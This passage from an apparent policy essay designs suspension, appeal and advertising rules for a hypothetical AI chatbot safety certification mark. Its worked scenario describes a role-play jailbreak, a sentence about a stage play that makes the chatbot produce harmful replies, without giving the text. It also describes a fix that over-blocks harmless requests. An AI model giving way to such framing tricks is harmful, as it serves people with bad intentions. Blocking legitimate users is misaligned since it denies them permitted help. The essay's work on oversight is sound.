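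The main drawback for Rowan is that a victim's lawyer could use its reports as evidence that it knew about the danger. Rowan might then prefer not to investigate rumours of a jailbreak, so the clause also accepts reports from outsiders. The verifier would have to sort through many mistaken or malicious reports.

> Clause 8. If the verifier confirms a failure on two separate samples, Keel suspends the mark within two days and announces the suspension on its public register. If Rowan reported the failure on time, it has 14 days to repair the failure before suspension. A configuration that is still failing 30 days after suspension loses the mark permanently.

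A company that breaches Khronos's adopters agreement has 30 days to fix the breach before Khronos can end the agreement. UNIX vendors may have up to 180 days to repair a product. If 1,000 businesses a month choose Rowan partly because of the mark, about 6,000 would rely on a claim that Rowan knew to be false during a 180-day repair period, compared with fewer than 70 during a two-day one. ENERGY STAR's immediate stop on shipments is the closest precedent for a two-day limit.

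Requiring two failed samples protects Rowan from bad luck. A chatbot whose long-run rate of harmful replies is 0.8% meets the standard, but if its replies are independent, it has about a 1.3% chance of exceeding 1% in any one test and about a 27% chance of doing so at least once in 24 tests a year. If a failure counts only when a second sample also fails, the yearly chance drops to about 0.4%.

One proposal is to give developers extra time when they report their own failures. This would make honesty less damaging to them, but buyers would see the mark on a faulty product for up to two weeks, so the register should show a warning from the first day.

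Suspension could also get Keel sued. The UNIX licence makes the vendor cover the trademark owner's losses from claims over the owner's decisions to withdraw the mark. A small non-profit would need similar protection, though it should perhaps pay for its own careless mistakes.

### Appeals

> Clause 9. Rowan may appeal to a panel of one member chosen by Keel, one chosen by Rowan, and one independent expert. None of them may work for an AI developer. The panel decides within 30 days and publishes its reasons. The mark stays suspended during the appeal.

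Khronos lets other companies in the scheme decide disputed submissions. If Keel did the same, Rowan's rivals would decide whether Rowan could advertise its product. Rowan might even vote on its own case if it sat on the board that hears final appeals.

The UNIX appeal committee is a better starting point. It consists of The Open Group's president or a nominee, an Open Group director chosen by the vendor, and an independent expert. If the two sides can't agree on the expert, the British Computer Society names one. The two sides share the costs equally. If Keel's three panellists each worked 40 hours at $200 an hour, an appeal would cost $24,000, so Rowan and Keel would each pay $12,000.

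The UNIX scheme also offers an anonymous review, in which a technical group considers a dispute without knowing whose product it concerns. This could work well for disputes about whether a test request was fair, but it would work less well for disputes about a chatbot's replies, because an expert might recognise the chatbot from its style.

One proposal is for the panel to publish its reasons. This would help other developers understand the standard, but the panel would have to leave out secret requests and anything that would help an attacker. Excluding developers' staff from the panel would also exclude some of the people who understand the tests best.

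### What Rowan may say

> Clause 10. Every claim must name the product, its configuration code, the version of the standard, the verifier and the date of the test, and link to the register. Rowan may not use the logo before the product passes, or describe the product as "safe" because it has passed.

Khronos allows the full logo on a product during its review if a footnote explains the product's status. If the Keel licence copied this rule unchanged, Rowan could show the logo on a chatbot that later failed its review. Requiring companies to wait for the result could disrupt a product launch, but that seems justified for a logo people can rely on.

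The required details resemble what MLCommons asks for when a developer advertises an AILuminate grade. But Keel shouldn't copy MLCommons's ban on publishing unofficial results, even if some of those results turn out to be wrong.

Suppose Rowan Assist 3 passes on 1 March 2027, with harmful content in 0.6% of its replies. Keel lists the configuration as RA3-01. The licence would allow this claim:

> "Rowan Assist 3 (configuration RA3-01) met Keel Standard 1.0 in tests by Fenwick Assurance on 1 March 2027. In those tests, 0.6% of replies to harmful requests were harmful; the limit is 1%. Other requests may give different results. The Keel register lists the current status."

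It would forbid this one:

> "Rowan's AI is certified safe by Keel."

The permitted claim answers the four questions about version, product, checker and breach. The forbidden claim seems to cover everything Rowan makes, and Keel never tested whether any of it was safe. It is also a much better advertisement, so Keel would have to watch for versions of it in Rowan's marketing.

### An update and a newly found failure

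In May 2027 Rowan rewrites the chatbot's standing instructions to make it friendlier. Clause 5 requires the new version to pass the behaviour test before release. It fails because it is too accommodating to people with bad intentions, and 1.4% of its replies are harmful. Customers keep using RA3-01, which still has the mark. Rowan revises the instructions again, and the chatbot passes with 0.7% and is released as RA3-02. The register shows both attempts, which together cost $16,800 and delayed the release by two weeks.

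On 9 August a student reports that adding a certain sentence about a stage play makes the chatbot answer almost any request. Fenwick tries it and gets harmful replies in 31 of 50 attempts. RA3-02 still scores 0.7% on the official list, because none of the list's requests mentions a play. It meets the standard as written, like the Wi-Fi devices that correctly followed a flawed protocol.

Keel therefore adds an urgent test on 16 August. It consists of 100 requests containing the sentence, each sent ten times, with the usual limit of 1%. RA3-02 gives harmful replies 60% of the time, and 61% on a second sample.

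Fenwick also inspects Rowan's incident log and learns that an employee had found the same trick on 2 August and got it to work in eight of ten attempts. Rowan should therefore have told Keel by 5 August. Because it didn't, it gets no extra time for repairs, and Keel suspends the mark on 18 August. Rowan takes the logo off its website but keeps the chatbot running. It could appeal, but a decision might take 30 days, and Rowan expects to finish a repair sooner.

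Rowan's engineers add a filter that detects the trick. On 6 September the chatbot passes the urgent test but answers only 93% of the harmless requests, because the filter also blocks requests from drama students. A week of adjustments raises this to 96%. The new configuration, RA3-03, passes every test on 14 September, and Keel restores the mark three days before the deadline.

Under Khronos's rules, Rowan could have kept the logo all summer.
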